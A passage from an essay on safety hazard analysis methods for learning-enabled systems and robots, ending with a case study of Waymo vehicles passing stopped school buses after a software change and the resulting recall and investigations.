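Other researchers have also favoured STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, for example, prefers it to functional hazard analysis, in which aircraft designers tabulate functions and their failures. But a method that finds more entries does not necessarily find more of the hazards that later cause harm. Leveson and Thomas describe a better test, in which analysts examined a system without knowing that it had already had an accident. They say that in some cases only STPA found the cause. Their handbook gives no figures for these tests and refers readers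 to workshop presentations, so it is hard to judge how often this happened or how fair the comparison was.

On this evidence, an analyst has good reason to add STPA to an FMEA but little reason to drop the FMEA. Sulaman and colleagues also concluded that the two methods complement each other.

### Methods for learned models

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objects more broadly to using FMEA and fault trees for AI. Engineers developed these methods for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software fails systematically. The same fault produces the same failure whenever the right circumstances arise, and only a change to the design or its documentation will remove the fault. Khlaaf argues that learned models also fail systematically, and can behave in ways that nobody would predict from their parts.

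This is a strong objection to putting failure rates on software. The Therac-25's makers assigned such a rate, but it gave no indication of the error already in the program. The objection is weaker when an analyst uses an FMEA only to list the forms a mistake can take and trace their effects. Khlaaf accepts that FMEA can be part of a wider system analysis, and recommends MIL-STD-882E as a basis for one. That standard calls for consulting past accidents, so Khlaaf's position is compatible with using them.

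Khlaaf also criticises catalogues that try to collect every harm from machine learning, because they do not show how a harm applies to a particular system or how likely it is there. Khlaaf proposes first describing the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For the delivery robot, these might be dry pavements, daylight and a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. An analyst can then ask what would happen if the robot operated outside those conditions.

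Another response is to adapt the old methods. Qi, Conmy and colleagues do this in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, where they apply guidewords at three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the model, and the inside of the model. The familiar guidewords LESS and MORE now refer to amounts of data, and PART OF now means an incomplete definition or setting. They also add WRONG, INVALID, INCOMPLETE, PERTURBED (for data an attacker has altered) and INCAPABLE (for data that nobody can label).

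They illustrate the method with an underwater vehicle that has to find its dock.

| Level | Guideword and subject | Result | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | NO action | The vehicle drifts off course. | The camera sends no data. |
| Development | WRONG label | The model's predictions are less accurate. | A person labelled the images incorrectly. |
| Inside the model | WRONG feature extraction | The model gives wrong outputs. | The developers chose an unsuitable setting. |

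The analyst then looks for links between the levels. If the same guideword appears at two levels, as in "no action" and "no localisation", the analyst asks whether one problem could have caused the other. A shared guideword is only a prompt to ask this question, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that two experts may choose different guidewords for the same problem.

The method's main benefit is that it prompts analysts to check places they might otherwise overlook, such as the labelling of images. Some of its entries are too broad to be much use. "The model gives wrong outputs", for example, is as broad as Kästner's "wrong prediction". CV-HAZOP is more specific about what can go wrong between a scene and a camera. Qi and colleagues did not test their method against others, so the underwater example shows how to use it but not whether it finds more than other methods do.

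### Robots that take any instruction

Most of these methods assume the analyst knows what the system is supposed to do. That assumption fails for a household robot that accepts spoken or written requests, because its owner can ask for something the designers never considered. In *ARGOS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) try to generate hazards from the request itself.

In one example, a robot is delivering hot soup while a child is playing. The software picks out the important parts of the scenario, such as "child" and "delivery", and looks up their properties in rules that experts wrote. A child can move suddenly and unpredictably, and a delivery has to stay steady. A language model then works out how these properties could combine to cause harm. If the child runs in front of the robot, an emergency stop could prevent a collision but spill the soup on the child.

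In a second stage, the software looks up relevant safety standards and the robot's physical limits, and a language model writes a testable requirement. For the soup, the requirement is that the robot brake gently enough not to spill it, even when a collision is possible. The designers would still have to check that gentle braking leaves enough distance to stop, or make the robot travel more slowly when it carries hot liquids.

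A list of past accidents might contain collisions with children and spills of hot liquid, but not the two together. Combining properties lets a short list cover many cases. For example, 50 properties form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Most of these combinations will be harmless or absurd, so a person or a tool has to sort them.

Chen and colleagues used ARGOS to expand 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazard scenarios by combining up to three factors. They compared these with scenarios from two simpler ways of prompting the same language model. Human raters and a second language model both preferred the ARGOS scenarios on the researchers' measures. Both judged written scenarios, and the researchers do not report whether the hazards occurred with a real robot.

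ARGOS also depends on a list, but of properties instead of accidents. If the experts forget that steam can block a camera's view, the software can't supply that property, and the language model has to generate it without that help. The software takes its factors from the words of the scenario, so they won't include a dog asleep in the hallway unless someone mentions it.

### Should analysts read the list first?

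Analysts who use both kinds of method must decide which to use first. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming faulty components at the start of an analysis, because this makes less obvious causes easier to overlook. Their advice comes from practice, and they give no data for it. Psychologists have studied a similar effect, called design fixation, in people who invent products. People who see an example before they begin tend to copy its features, sometimes including its faults. This is only indirect evidence, because inventing a product is different from looking for hazards.

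In the Farsight study, participants listed more harms on their own after using the tool, which suggests that examples can also widen people's thinking. Past incidents may have contributed little to this, though. Examples may help beginners, who have few ideas of their own, more than they help experienced analysts.

The best argument for working unaided first is that an analyst cannot forget a list after reading it. Working unaided also lets a team estimate how much the list leaves out. Suppose a list of past accidents has 40 hazards that apply to the robot, and a team that has not read it finds 30, of which 20 are on the list. The team has found 10 hazards that the list lacks, and capture-recapture suggests that both missed another 10. These numbers mean very little if the team has read the list first.

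Having analysts search for hazards before they see the list has drawbacks. Inexperienced analysts may spend hours rediscovering hazards they could have read about in an accident report. A team may also grow attached to the hazards it found itself and hurry through the listed ones, which would be a serious mistake if one of those has already killed somebody. Experienced analysts remember many past accidents, so their work is never completely independent of the list.

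For most projects, a short search for hazards before consulting the lists still seems worthwhile. Two people could each spend a couple of hours examining the system, compare notes, and then go through the accident reports and error classifications in full. Recording which source first produced each hazard would show the next team what the lists contributed. If there is time for only the search or the lists, the lists are probably the better choice for a team with little experience.

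### A well-known hazard that Waymo did not control

Even a complete list does not make a system safe, because a company can know about a hazard and still fail to control it. US drivers learn to stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, since children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars stopped for school buses, but in the autumn of 2025 some drove on too soon. Michigan Public (2025) quotes a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, about a car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

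Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. It had not caused this problem until Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the road.

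This closely fits Leveson's argument. Not blocking a bus and improving predictions are both sensible aims, but together they made the car end its stop too soon. An analyst who applied the fourth row of the STPA table to "stop for a school bus" would at least have had to ask what could make the car move again.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the new software widely. |
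| 22 September 2025 | A car drives on in the first known case. |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation. |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo installs a correction in all the affected cars. |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin. |
| November 2026 | NHTSA begins to examine whether the correction worked. |

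Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. NHTSA's first investigation began with news coverage, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that same month while studying a rise in such events.

The violations continued after the correction. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin district's bus cameras had recorded 23 violations by late January, and that the district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. Waymo said that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week across the country. The violations may therefore be rare per encounter, but dividing one city's count by a rough national total would not give a valid rate.

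At least one of the later violations seems to have had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the January case. The car was the first in its direction to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the hazard is not limited to driverless cars.

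In a fault tree, both cases would come under the same hazard, "the car passes a school bus while children may be crossing". The November correction addressed the branch in which the software decides to clear the road, and it might not help when a person gives the car a wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant said "No", so an analyst could list a poor picture, a delayed picture and an unclear question as possible causes, all marked "inferred".

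NHTSA's latest inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can illegally pass a school bus without being cited.

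Neither statistical estimate would have revealed this in advance. After the first report, a Good-Turing count treats every further school-bus violation as a known type, and if two teams both list the hazard, the overlap only makes the analysis look more complete. Developers therefore need to retest for known hazards whenever they change the software, even if the change seems unrelated. For Waymo, that would have meant checking that its cars still waited for school buses after it changed how they predicted other traffic.
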